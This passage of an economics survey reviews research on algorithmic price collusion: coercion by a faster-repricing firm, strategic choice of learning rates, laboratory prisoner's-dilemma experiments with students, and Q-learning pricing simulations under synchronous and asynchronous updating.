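| α = 3/4, full commitment | 1.81, 1.11 | 1.94, 0.87 |
| Instant response, full commitment | 1.93, 1.21 | 2.15, 0.76 |
| Full collusion | 2.00, 1.00 | 2.00, 1.00 |

Speed or commitment alone raises prices by at most 14%, while together they roughly double them. The fast firm's threat to undercut a disobedient rival needs no commitment, because the fast firm would want to do that anyway. Its promise to hold its price at 1.93 when the slow firm charges 2.15 does need commitment, because dropping to 1.38 would raise its profit from 1.21 to 1.43. A slow firm that expected this drop would never charge 2.15, and prices would fall back to 1.05 and 1.14.

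When the fast firm responds instantly, the slow firm earns 0.76 regardless of how strong the commitment is, only 0.01 more than under competition. This barely counts as cooperation, since nearly all the gain goes to the fast firm.

Consumers can do slightly worse than under full collusion because the fast firm pushes its rival's price above the cartel level. In the example, consumer surplus (what the products are worth to buyers beyond what they pay) is 2.25 under competition, 1.00 under full collusion and about 0.97 with an instant response and full commitment. Almost all the harm comes from prices approaching the cartel level, and a speed advantage well short of an instant response is enough to bring them close to it. With ten slow rivals instead of one, the fast firm can still hold prices 18% above the competitive level.

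A marketplace that controls how often its sellers can reprice also controls α. Brown and MacKay calculate that a marketplace maximizing the combined profit of its two sellers would give one seller full commitment and set α at about 0.8. If α rose further, the fast firm would gain less than its rival would lose. A marketplace that gives consumers at least as much weight as sellers would choose equal speeds and no commitment, which is the theoretical case for applying the same limit on pricing frequency to all sellers.

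### Rivals that learn only from their own profits

So far the slow firm has understood the rule it faces. The same paper also considers a slow firm that sees only its own prices and profits. It tries two prices and keeps moving its price in whichever direction raised profit, as an online shop might in price experiments. If two firms both learn this way and reprice at the same time, they end up at the competitive price of 1.

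The fast firm now uses a simpler rule and always responds with a fixed percentage of its rival's price. When the slow firm tests a lower or higher price, the fast firm follows, so the slow firm gains or loses few customers. With an instant response, the slow firm's sales appear to fall by only 0.29 for each unit increase in its price, although they would fall by 0.75 if the fast firm's price stayed the same. The slow firm concludes that its customers hardly care about price and raises its own to 1.73. With an α of 0.5, the slow firm's price settles at 1.33.

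In a simulation with an α of 0.7, the learner reached its final price after about 20 periods. Random shifts in demand made it misread some experiments, but prices still approached the same level on average. This is a weaker form of coercion, because the slow firm's price never exceeds the cartel level, but it requires much less of the slow firm, which need not know that it has a rival.

### What the coercion result depends on

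The coercive equilibrium exists even if the slow firm cares about the future, but it is then no longer the only equilibrium, because ordinary collusion also becomes possible. Other punishments can also sustain high prices. A fast firm that committed to giving its product away after an undercut could enforce even higher prices. If the two firms are identical, a fast firm that only matched its rival's price instantly would bring both to the cartel price of 2, whatever its degree of commitment.

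The fast firm has to see its rival's actual price. False alarms do little harm, because the rule starts afresh each period and a misread price disrupts only the rest of that hour. But secret discounts would defeat the rule, since it cannot respond to a price cut that the software doesn't detect.

Equal speed protects against high prices only if firms can revise their rules as often as their prices. Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, study two sellers whose algorithms both respond almost instantly, but who can replace those algorithms only occasionally. Suppose seller A always charges the competitive price. Seller B loses nothing by adopting a rule that copies A's price, since both then charge the competitive price. When A next revises its algorithm, it sees that B will match a price increase. A can then adopt the copying rule too and start at the monopoly price, and both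 stay there. With only two possible prices and standard forms of demand, monopoly pricing is the only equilibrium outcome. With more possible prices, both sellers still earn more than under competition in every equilibrium where their rules respond only to current prices.

Commitment is therefore the assumption to examine first, and it is hard to observe from outside. A company may leave its pricing rule unchanged for months out of habit yet override it when a large profit is on offer, and the model counts only leaving the rule unchanged as commitment. *What's 'algorithmic coercion'* (Gelman, 2026) reports MacKay as saying that the research had not explored which companies use the practice or what effects it has. There is some market evidence on unequal speed, including from a legal settlement under which one Australian petrol retailer lost its quick view of rivals' prices.

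### Choosing how fast to learn

An algorithm can reprice every second and still be slow to change its strategy. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) shows why a firm might want its algorithm to change strategy slowly. In the paper's model, two firms play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can charge a high or a low price. Each firm's algorithm charges the high price with some probability and keeps adjusting that probability in the direction that raises current profit. The low price earns more whatever the rival charges, so both probabilities fall to zero in finite time and stay there. Each firm's only decision is its algorithm's learning rate, which multiplies the speed of adjustment. The firm sets this rate at the start to maximise its discounted profit over time.

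A firm that learns faster drops its price first and takes customers from a rival that still often charges the high price. Its speed also affects how fast the rival learns. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, charging the low price gains a firm 2 if its rival's price is high (5 instead of 3) and 1 if it is low (1 instead of 0). As one firm drops its price, the other has less to gain from following, so its algorithm learns more slowly and the first firm can exploit it for longer. With these payoffs, the firms' learning rates are strategic substitutes. Each firm always wants to learn faster, so there is no equilibrium unless something caps the learning rate, in which case both choose the cap.

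Under strategic complements, a firm gains more from a low price when its rival's price is also low. In the paper's example, both firms get 8 if both prices are high and −1 if both are low. If only one firm charges the low price, it gets 9 and its rival gets −3. So switching to the low price gains a firm 1 against a high-price rival and 2 against a low-price one. A firm that learns quickly therefore also speeds up its rival's learning and shortens the period in which both do well.

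Suppose both algorithms start with a 90% chance of charging the high price, the discount rate is 1 per unit of time and the rival's learning rate is 1. A firm then does best with a slightly lower learning rate, about 0.91. The rival has the same reason to slow down, and the two firms keep lowering their learning rates until both are about 0.48.

At those rates the algorithms take 2.5 units of time to reach the competitive price, compared with 1.2 if both had chosen a rate of 1. After discounting, the firms collect about 59% of what they would have gained from permanently high prices, up from 39%. The equilibrium learning rate is proportional to the discount rate, so patient firms learn more slowly. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the algorithms in this example would need about 50 years to reach the competitive price, and a regulator who tested only their long-run prices would miss the higher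 prices charged before then.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists under strategic complements if a low-price firm loses enough when its rival drops its price too. It exists only for certain starting points, and the result depends heavily on prices starting high, because these algorithms never raise a price. They can prolong existing high prices, perhaps left over from an earlier cartel, but cannot create them. The model also assumes that firms stick to their chosen rates. A firm that could secretly speed up its algorithm halfway through might well do so.

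Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) study a similar choice numerically in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. Each simulated firm picks a pretrained strategy and a rate at which to keep updating it. In a small prisoner's dilemma example, the equilibrium pairs an agent that keeps learning with one that always copies its partner's last action, and the two cooperate. The copying agent resembles the committed firm in the coercion model, since its strategy stays fixed while its partner adapts to it. In the pricing games, firms with equal costs could reach collusive equilibria with every type of algorithm in the study. When costs differed, collusion became much weaker among Q-learning algorithms, which keep a running estimate of the long-run value of each action. The numerical examples of coercion and slow learning all use identical firms, so they may overstate what unequal or slow algorithms would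 achieve in a market where costs differ.

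## Laboratory experiments with people

The models make two testable predictions about speed. Faster reactions should make cooperation easier if agents see each other's actions exactly. If they see only noisy signals, cooperation should peak at an intermediate speed, and delayed reports should help patient partners cooperate. Experiments with students strongly support the first prediction for pairs. Support for the second is much weaker, and delayed reports reduced cooperation in the one experiment that tested them directly.

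### A prisoner's dilemma in continuous time

Friedman and Oprea paired students anonymously for 60-second games and gave them new partners after each game. In the continuous version described earlier, the screen showed each switch between cooperating and defecting within 50 milliseconds. A second version divided the minute into eight equal subperiods. Only the choice standing at the end of a subperiod counted, and students saw their partner's choice only then. A one-shot version had a single choice for the whole minute. The payoffs and the length of the game were the same in all versions. The subperiods lengthened both the period of fixed action and the observation lag, so the experiment tests the effect of total reaction time but can't separate the effects of its two parts.

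Two students who cooperated for the whole minute earned 10 points each, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. Friedman and Oprea varied the other two payoffs to make cooperation easier or harder. The table gives the median share of the minute that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, excluding the first 12 games.

| Lone defector earns | Two defectors earn | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One-shot |
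|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All four variants | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

Cooperation averaged nearly 80% in continuous time and about 30% with eight subperiods, a slightly smaller gap than between the medians. The payoffs strongly affected cooperation with eight subperiods but had little effect in continuous time.

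Students were far more forgiving than the grim trigger. Pairs that did not start out cooperating typically began after about three seconds and continued until the last few seconds of the game. If one student defected, the other usually followed within 0.62 seconds. But when a defection came before the last ten seconds, the defector was the first to return to cooperation in 82% of cases, and 85% of such pairs eventually resumed mutual cooperation. In a remark published in 1952, John Nash described a similar expectation for an early experiment with 100 rounds. He predicted play close to the grim trigger, with a few tests of the opponent and some aggression at the end.

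Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of subperiods from 2 to 60, using the payoffs of 18 and 4. With two or four subperiods, the median pair never cooperated. With 60 subperiods of one second each, cooperation came close to its level in continuous time. Between these extremes, cooperation fell almost linearly as the subperiods became longer.

### Why cooperation survives a known end

The students could see how much time was left, so the backward reasoning described earlier should have ruled out cooperation from the start. Friedman and Oprea compare two mistakes to explain why this reasoning has little force when reactions are fast.

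Suppose both students plan to cooperate until a moment each has chosen, and to answer any earlier defection as quickly as they can. Neither knows when the other will stop cooperating. With the payoffs of 18 and 4, a student who stops half a minute before the partner would have loses about 2.9 points, because both spend most of that half minute defecting. A student who plans never to stop first loses much less. If the partner defects first, the student loses 4 points per minute until reacting, and also misses the extra 8 points per minute from being the first to defect. With a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, the two losses add up to 0.12 points whenever the partner stops, or about half a cent at the rate the students were paid.

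With eight subperiods, a player takes 7.5 seconds to react. A player who waits too long loses 1.5 points, and one who stops half a minute too soon loses 2.25, so the case for waiting is weaker. With payoffs of 18 and 8, stopping early is the safer choice, because waiting too long loses 2 points and stopping too soon loses only 0.75. Cooperation did collapse in this variant.

If people tolerate small losses of this kind, many patterns of play become stable, including some without cooperation. Friedman and Oprea select one family of them, in which stopping times are spread evenly over the last part of the game, and derive the median share of time that a pair cooperates:

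1 − √2 × xτ/(10 − y).

Here x is the lone defector's payoff, y is the payoff from mutual defection and τ is the reaction time as a fraction of the whole game. With x = 18 and y = 4, the formula predicts 96% cooperation in continuous time, 47% with eight subperiods and none with four. The observed medians were 89%, 50% and zero. The formula was less accurate for the payoffs most favorable to cooperation with eight subperiods, where it predicted 59% and the students reached 75%. Friedman and Oprea chose this explanation after seeing their first results, but new sessions with 2 to 60 subperiods then supported it.

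Reaction time matters only relative to how long the relationship lasts, as in the threshold for games without a known end. Here, though, cooperation declines gradually as reactions slow, because students have more to lose by waiting.

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2011), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, tested whether a known end affects cooperation. They had 192 students play continuous prisoner's dilemmas of either fixed length or random length with the same expected duration. In games averaging 60 seconds, students cooperated about 66% of the time with a fixed end and 67% with a random one. In games averaging 20 seconds, the figures were 63% and 52%, so a known end was associated with more cooperation. Experiments with a few separate rounds had found the reverse. In one by Pedro Dal Bó, cooperation averaged 28% in games that ended at random after an expected two rounds,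 and 12.5% in games that always had two rounds.

Students who knew when the game would end cooperated more at the beginning and much less at the end than students whose games ended at a random time. In the 60-second games, 18% were cooperating at the final instant with a fixed end, against 65% with a random end. Pairs that broke off cooperation for good did so later as they gained experience, on average 5.8 seconds before the end over the first eight games and 3.4 seconds before it over the last seven. In earlier experiments with ten-round games, by contrast, cooperation near the end fell further as players gained experience.

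In the random-end games, the theoretical threshold was also a poor guide to actual behaviour. Bigoni and colleagues calculate that if students need a second to react, the grim trigger can sustain cooperation in games that last only two seconds on average. Games of 20 and 60 seconds are both far above this limit, yet cooperation was 15 percentage points lower in the 20-second games.

### More players and finer choices

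Fast reactions increased cooperation much less in groups of four. Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014), in *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment*, gave each student 25 tokens to keep or put into a common pot. Each token kept earned its owner 1 point, while each token in the pot earned all four members 0.3 points apiece. If everybody contributed everything, each member earned 30 points, compared with 25 if nobody contributed. But if one member kept all their tokens and the other three contributed everything, those three earned only 22.5 points each.

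Some groups could change their contributions at any moment for ten minutes, while others made one decision a minute over the same period. Everyone could see what each member gave, either immediately or at the end of the minute. Even so, the median contribution in continuous time was only about 16% of the tokens, and the improvement over one-minute decisions was small and statistically uncertain.

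Faster interaction raised contributions once students could also type messages to one another. The median contribution rose to 100% and stayed there in continuous time, but was less than half as high when students made decisions once a minute. The difference was statistically significant even though each treatment had only five or six groups. Buttons with fixed messages such as "go left" and "stay still" had no significant effect.

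Oprea and colleagues attribute the difference to coordination. In a pair, a student who briefly starts cooperating is plainly inviting the partner to do the same. In a group of four, each of the others may think the invitation is meant for someone else, or wait to see who responds. It is also harder to punish one member, because withholding a contribution hurts everyone. With free text, groups could make agreements that included all four members, and in continuous time they almost never broke them. With one-minute decisions, two of the three such agreements that groups made early on failed.

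Larger groups usually face a greater temptation to defect, which the threshold already takes into account. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) held that temptation constant across group sizes. Its 142 participants played continuous games of random length, averaging 60 seconds, in groups of two to nine. Group size did not change what a lone defector, a lone cooperator or each member of a group acting in unison earned, so the threshold for sustaining cooperation stayed the same. Average cooperation still fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and trios learned to cooperate more as the session went on, but larger groups didn't, and in groups of four or more, everyone rarely or never cooperated at once.

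A likely reason is that a larger group has more people who can spoil an attempt to cooperate. Suppose every other player either follows the grim trigger or always defects, and that everyone can react within a tenth of a second. With the mildest of the experiment's payoffs, a member of a pair should cooperate if there is at least a 0.2% chance that the partner is willing. In a group of nine, the chance must be at least 45% for each of the other eight. Consistent with this, cooperation fell by about nine percentage points when Martínez-Martínez and Normann reduced what a lone cooperator earned, although this payoff does not affect the threshold for sustaining cooperation.

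In their larger groups, participants saw what share of the group was cooperating but not who had defected, so coarser monitoring may have contributed to the decline. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Oprea and colleagues' groups could see each member's contribution and still failed to cooperate without chat.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann also let some participants choose any degree of cooperation on a slider instead of switching between two actions. Cooperation was much lower with the slider, and very few pairs came close to cooperating fully. The slider allowed cautious players to begin with a small concession and increase it when others responded, but too few were willing to raise their own level first. This matters for pricing because sellers choose from many possible prices, which the prisoner's dilemma simplifies to two actions.

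The results for pairs look robust. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's pairs cooperated 66% of the time, compared with 67% in Bigoni and colleagues' earlier experiment, which had the same payoffs and random 60-second horizon. The evidence therefore supports a strong effect of fast reactions when two players have two actions each and can see each other's actions perfectly. It gives little reason to expect the same effect in groups of four or more without communication.

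### Collusion with noisy prices

People can cooperate even when their information about each other's actions is noisy. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, subjects sustained cooperation whether they saw past actions exactly, through noisy public signals, or through noisy private signals, though their strategies differed. In theory, noise should also change the effect of speed, making collusion easiest when players can adjust their actions at an intermediate speed.

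Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested this in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* (2019), using a simplified version of Sannikov and Skrzypacz's market. Two students, acting as firms, each produced three or four units. The price was 12 minus their total output, plus a random shock, and the students saw the price but not each other's output. On average, each earned 2 points per period if both restricted output to three units, and nothing if both produced four. If only one produced four, that student earned 4 on average and the other lost 1. An extra unit lowered the expected price by 1, while the shock had a standard deviation of 1.3, so a single low price was poor evidence of cheating.

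The treatments fixed output for one, two or three periods at a time. After each block, the game continued with a probability of 0.90, 0.82 or 0.74, which kept its expected length at 10 to 11.5 periods. In theory, these values allow collusion only when output is fixed for two periods. If it is fixed for one, students have too little evidence to judge each other, and if it is fixed for three, a cheater profits for too long.

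| Output fixed for | Collusion possible in theory | Collusion without chat | Collusion with chat | Unbroken collusion from the start, with chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | No | 28% | 70% | 2.9 periods |
| 2 periods | Yes | 24% | 74% | 5.9 periods |
| 3 periods | No | 23% | 66% | 3.1 periods |

Without communication, students chose the lower output only about a quarter of the time, and flexibility made no significant difference. The theory allows for this result, because competing is an equilibrium even where collusion is possible, and the students may have failed to coordinate. Bigoni and her co-authors therefore repeated the experiment with two minutes of free chat before each game. Collusion nearly tripled, including in the two treatments where in theory it cannot last.

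This time collusion peaked at intermediate flexibility, as predicted, but the peak was small. The raw collusion rates in the table do not differ significantly. But games happened to run longer in the two-period treatment, which gave collusion more time to break down. After adjusting for game length, collusion was highest when output was fixed for two periods. It was 11 percentage points lower when output was fixed for one period and 13 points lower when it was fixed for three. Unbroken collusion also lasted longest in the two-period treatment, although the difference from the one-period treatment is not significant after the same adjustment.

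A weak result is unsurprising with these parameters. The harshest threat available to the students was to stop colluding for good. Even with the best possible test of the price, that threat is only about 2% stronger than deterrence requires in the two-period treatment, and slightly too weak in the one-period treatment. Bigoni and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives may have differed too little between treatments to produce a large effect.

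The chats are separate evidence that the students understood the problem of false alarms. Students discussed tolerating a low price or waiting for more evidence before punishing in 18.5% of chats when they could change output every period, compared with 9.5% and 4.8% in the less flexible treatments. One student wrote, "If you get a loss its the shock not me". Chats of this kind were associated with longer collusion in both the one-period and the two-period treatments, even though a promise to wait is worthless in theory because each firm can exploit the other's patience. Across all treatments, talking raised collusion by more than 40 percentage points, several times the effect of flexibility.

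### A direct test of delayed information

This experiment varied how long students had to keep an action. Testing the claim about batched reports requires keeping that period fixed and varying only when the information arrives. Evdokimov and Rahman (2014) did this in *Cooperative Institutions* with 248 students at the University of Minnesota. The paper is still unpublished, going by Evdokimov's list of publications.

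Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma in periods of 0.15 seconds. In each period, two cooperators earned 15 points each, two defectors earned 2 each, and a lone defector earned 20 while the partner got nothing. The students saw only a line that moved one step up or down each period, not their earnings or each other's actions. The line had a 75% chance of rising if both cooperated and a 50% chance otherwise. Games ended at random after an average of 700 periods, or 105 seconds. Some students watched the line move live, while others saw its movements only at the end of each 15-second block.

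A downward step is twice as likely after a defection, so the likelihood ratio is 2. By the earlier formula for losses from false alarms, partners who see the line in real time can average at most 15 − 5/(2 − 1), or 10 points per period. Seeing it after a delay should let them earn much more. They could agree to stop cooperating only if a block of 100 periods contained at least 37 downward steps, compared with an average of 25 under cooperation. Partners who kept cooperating would trigger this punishment in only about one block in 200, and would earn more than 14.5 points per period.

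Students who saw the line live and could not communicate cooperated 56% of the time. Delaying the information lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points and earnings by 1.25 points per period, from an average of 9.9. A pilot experiment with 66 students and different parameters had found a similar effect.

Pairs with delayed information were less likely to start by cooperating, which accounted for much of the drop in cooperation. Once Evdokimov and Rahman controlled for the first actions, the remaining effect of delay on mutual cooperation was no longer significant. Their explanation is that live information helps people find out what kind of partner they have. The theory of batched reports leaves out this benefit because it assumes that partners already know each other's strategies.

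Other students could announce how often they intended to cooperate and how they would respond to the line. These announcements raised cooperation by 11 percentage points, and with live information they raised average earnings above the theoretical limit of 10. Lengthening the periods from 0.15 seconds to one second had no significant effect.

So the experiment doesn't support the idea that people will take advantage of delayed reports when given them, but it doesn't show that they can't. To do so, the students would have had to settle on something like the 37-step rule without discussing it, and trust strangers to follow it in games that lasted seven blocks on average.

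### From students to software

In a game that lasts a minute, reacting faster than people do would raise cooperation only slightly. By Friedman and Oprea's formula, cutting the reaction time from 0.6 seconds to a millisecond would raise cooperation from 96% to almost 100% with the payoffs of 18 and 4. Software speed would matter more in short encounters. Two programs that react in 10 milliseconds and meet for one second have the same ratio of reaction time to game length as the students had.

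Programs might not cooperate as much as the students did. The students cooperated almost to the end because defecting at the perfect moment was worth about half a cent. A program that pursues every fraction of a cent would not ignore that gain, and if it knew when the game would end, it could reason backward from the end and defect from the start. Some students also defected so briefly that their partner had no time to react, and gained a fraction of a cent each time. Friedman and Oprea treat this mainly as error or boredom, but a program much faster than its partner could do it thousands of times a minute.

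The experiments with noise are less informative about very fast software. Students could hardly respond separately to steps that arrived every 0.15 seconds, so they had to pool several before acting, which in theory should have helped them cooperate. With one-second periods they could respond to every step, yet they cooperated about as much. But each step provided equally strong evidence at both speeds, with a likelihood ratio of 2. Evdokimov and Rahman's experiment therefore did not reproduce the mechanism in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model, where collusion collapses because the evidence behind each decision weakens as decisions become faster.

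People also keep promises that nobody can enforce, which probably explains part of the effect of chat. Pricing programs that see only one another's prices are like the students without chat, who rarely colluded under noise. Language-model agents can write messages and have learned from human text, so they may respond to agreements more as people do. Researchers have tested them in a version of the continuous game.

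Students play a few dozen games at most, usually against strangers, whereas software can practise millions of times against the same opponent. The harm from delayed information may arise because students don't know what to expect of their partner. If so, agents that share a long history or are copies of the same program might not suffer from it. They would then be better able than students to use the pooled evidence that a delay provides.

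## Simulations of learning pricing algorithms

Economists simulate pricing algorithms competing against each other to see whether the algorithms can learn, by trial and error, the punishments that the theory describes. Many of the algorithms end up charging high prices, but researchers disagree about whether punishment is the reason. The simulations also show that it can matter whether the algorithms reprice at the same moments, a timing effect that the theory leaves out.

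### How two algorithms learn to price

Most of this work follows a set-up that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In every period, each firm's algorithm picks one of 15 prices, which run from just below the competitive price of 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of 1.93. The algorithm remembers both firms' prices from the previous period. There are 225 such pairs, called states, and the algorithm keeps a table with one cell for each combination of state and price, which makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. The cell Q(s, p) holds its current estimate of its total discounted profit if it charges p in state s and then always chooses the price with the highest estimate.

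After each period the algorithm revises the cell it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next state].

The discount factor δ is 0.95 per period. Each period, the algorithm updates the estimate in one cell. The learning rate α sets how far that estimate moves towards the value calculated from the latest period, and α = 0.1 moves it a tenth of the way. The other 3,374 cells stay as they were, so the algorithm must sometimes pick a price at random to learn about them. It picks at random all the time at first and almost never by the end.

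Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. With mid-range settings, the algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to settle on a strategy. The average collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the joint monopoly profit, ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. Lowering the discount factor δ to 0.35 cut the index to 0.16, and algorithms without memory also earned little more than the competitive profit. Both results fit the theory, because collusion requires firms to remember past prices so they can punish a price cut, and to value future profits enough for that punishment to deter them.

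High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the algorithms may have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The usual test is to switch learning off, force one algorithm to undercut its rival for one period, and then let both follow their tables again. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the rival also cut its price, and both prices then returned to their earlier levels. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of algorithms. The rival cut its price in 1,013 of them, by 0.30 on average, and prices took about five periods to recover. The undercutting firm gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards, and undercutting was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

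In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), Klein made pricing algorithms take turns setting prices. They learned collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from, but with more prices they increasingly fell into uneven price cycles above the competitive level. In another 2021 study, Calvano and his co-authors had algorithms choose output while seeing only a price affected by random demand shocks, and these also learned to collude. This is consistent with the theoretical result that noise destroys collusion among fast firms, because the simulation kept the length of a period fixed, which also fixed the strength of the evidence behind each decision.

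### Repricing on random clocks

Real shops rarely reprice in unison or strictly in turn. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) therefore models two firms, each with a clock that rings at random moments, at the same average rate for both. When a firm's clock rings, it reprices, and its rival reprices at the same moment with probability q. The firms always reprice together at q = 1 and practically never at q = 0. At q = 0.5, two-thirds of each firm's price changes coincide with its rival's. In a real market, synchrony would depend on how reliably each firm's software reacts to the other's changes and how often an event such as a surge in demand prompts both to reprice. A platform that processes its sellers' price changes could set the degree of synchrony directly.

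Conjeaud and colleagues compare three versions of an algorithm that differ in the information they have about the rival's price. The first has none and keeps a single estimate for each price. The second uses the average price the rival has charged since the algorithm's own last update, rounded to the nearest price on the grid. The third uses the rival's current price. At q = 1, the rival's price never changes between updates, so the average equals the current price, and the second and third versions both reduce to Calvano and colleagues' algorithm.

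| What the algorithm sees of its rival | Always repricing together (q = 1) | Never repricing together (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High prices, if the algorithm rarely experiments | Close to competitive |
| Average price since its own last update | High prices, with a punishment pattern | Profits barely above those from random pricing; hardly any punishment pattern |
| Current price | High prices, with a punishment pattern | Profits still very high; punishment pattern persists |

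The version that observes nothing chose among 20 prices and kept experimenting at a constant rate. Conjeaud and colleagues ran it 100 times for each combination of q and experimentation rate. They count a collusion index below 0.043 as competitive, because the coarse price grid alone can produce an index that high. For a given experimentation rate, the index rose with synchrony, and there was hardly any collusion when q was low.

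These algorithms can't punish anyone, so something else must raise their prices. Suppose two algorithms that consider only immediate payoffs play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both currently defect. Each once earned 5 by defecting against a cooperator but now earns 1, so its estimate for defecting falls from 5 towards 1. Its estimate for cooperating, say 1.5, doesn't change while it defects. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for defecting drops below 1.5 after 20 updates. If both algorithms reach this point together, they switch to cooperating and earn 3, so their estimates for cooperating rise and they continue. Eventually one of them experiments with defecting, earns more than it did by cooperating, and the cycle starts again.

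If only one algorithm switches to cooperating, it earns 0 because the other still defects. A single update then cuts its estimate for cooperating from 1.5 to 1.35, below its current estimate of 1.49 for defecting, so it goes back to defecting. The other algorithm has earned 5 by defecting and has even less reason to switch. Conjeaud and colleagues demonstrated this in one representative run, in which two such algorithms updated in step 100,000 times and then at independent times. Once the timing was independent, the phases of cooperation stopped and both algorithms defected most of the time.

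The two versions that observe the rival's prices had 15 prices, a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95. Each algorithm made a million updates as its experimentation faded out, with only ten runs for each value of q. To look for punishment, Conjeaud and colleagues forced random price cuts after training and recorded both firms' prices over the next 30 updates. (The main text gives ten cuts per run and the appendix five.) They compared these paths with the reactions of untrained algorithms, using a measure that treats two paths as similar if they have the same shape, even if they unfold at different speeds. At q = 1, the average distance was about 13 between two trained reactions and 22 between a trained and an untrained one. A clustering program could separate the trained reactions from the untrained ones without labels.

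With current prices, it could still do so at q = 0. An algorithm that reprices at a random moment sees its rival's current price and can respond, much as Klein's algorithms did when they took turns, so a price cut goes unanswered only until the rival's next update.

With averages, the trained reactions became hard to distinguish from untrained ones as q fell. In one example from Conjeaud and colleagues, the learned strategies lead to two different resting points, both with low profits, and prices take longer to settle after a disturbance. This is surprising because the average isn't a very coarse signal. At q = 0, there is a 50% chance that the rival hasn't repriced since the algorithm's last update, and then the average equals the current price.

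The trouble is probably that the algorithm can't tell when this is so. Suppose a rival charges 1.78 for nine-tenths of the interval and then drops to 1.47. The average is about 1.75, which looks like a one-step cut on the price grid. After the rival returns to 1.78, the average may still be low, so the algorithm punishes a firm that is already cooperating again. In the theory, delayed reports helped patient partners because pooling filtered out noise. The prices here contain no noise, so averaging them only loses information.

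Prices stayed above the competitive level even when the algorithms lost the punishment pattern. Two firms that pick at random from these 15 prices score about 0.5 on the collusion index, because most of the prices are well above the competitive one. Algorithms that score barely more than this still overcharge customers considerably. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms publish averages over time instead of current prices. Their evidence shows that this ends coordination, but not that it restores competition. The version that saw nothing did reach roughly competitive prices at q = 0, but it had only 20 estimates to learn, compared with 3,375.

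### What a period means to a learning algorithm

None of these simulations tests the effect of speed. In Conjeaud and colleagues' model, the discount factor applies once per update, however much time has passed, and each update uses the average profit since the last one rather than the total. Doubling the speed of both clocks would therefore change nothing, as long as the algorithms made the same number of updates. In the theory, by contrast, a shorter period brings the discount factor closer to 1, because less time passes between decisions.

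Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that the usual discount factors imply extreme impatience when converted to real time. With a factor of 0.99 per half-hour, a dollar earned a year from now is worth about 10^−77 dollars today. Discounting at 5% a year corresponds to a factor of about 0.999997 per half-hour, but Q-learning learns very slowly at such values. If an algorithm keeps charging the same price in the same state, each update closes only a fraction α(1 − δ) of the gap between its estimate and the true value. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, it closes nearly two-thirds of the gap in 200 updates. With the same α but δ = 0.999997 and half-hour periods, closing that much of the gap would take about 200 years.

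Changing the discount factor δ thus changes how fast the algorithm learns as well as how much it values the future. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ below 0.35, profits rose slightly instead of falling further, which they attribute to the change in effective learning speed. Simulating faster repricing only by raising δ would mix the two effects.

Frick's solution is to drop discounting and use algorithms that maximise average profit per period. They use neural networks instead of a table, so they can choose any price in the range and apply what they learn about one price to similar ones. In 100 runs, they settled within about 50,000 periods. The collusion index averaged only about 0.3, below Frick's benchmark of 0.4 for uniform pricing. A forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, and in the rest the gain was usually tiny. On its own, the 36% figure is weak evidence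 that the algorithms learned to punish, because the share was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. The better evidence is that when the cut was unprofitable, the rival consistently responded with a lower price and then returned to the higher one.

Maximising average profit amounts to setting the discount rate to zero. The theoretical threshold limits the discount rate multiplied by the reaction time, so a discount rate of zero allows cooperation at any speed. Frick's method avoids the artificial impatience of earlier simulations, but it can't show how much cooperation is lost when reactions slow down.

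Repricing speed affects how soon algorithms can learn to collude, because they learn once per period. The 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed would take 97 years if firms repriced hourly and about 20 months if they repriced every minute. Frick's 50,000 periods would take almost six years at the hourly rate. Firms can't shorten periods indefinitely, because each must be long enough for customers to respond to the new price.

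Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion*, object that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter for the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits 300 periods away have almost no weight, so an algorithm that needs hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices gains almost nothing from them. They add that the simulations commit both competitors to the same algorithm from the same moment. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, find little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. These simulations are therefore better at showing which mechanisms are possible than at predicting how often real software will collude.

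### Punishment or failure to explore

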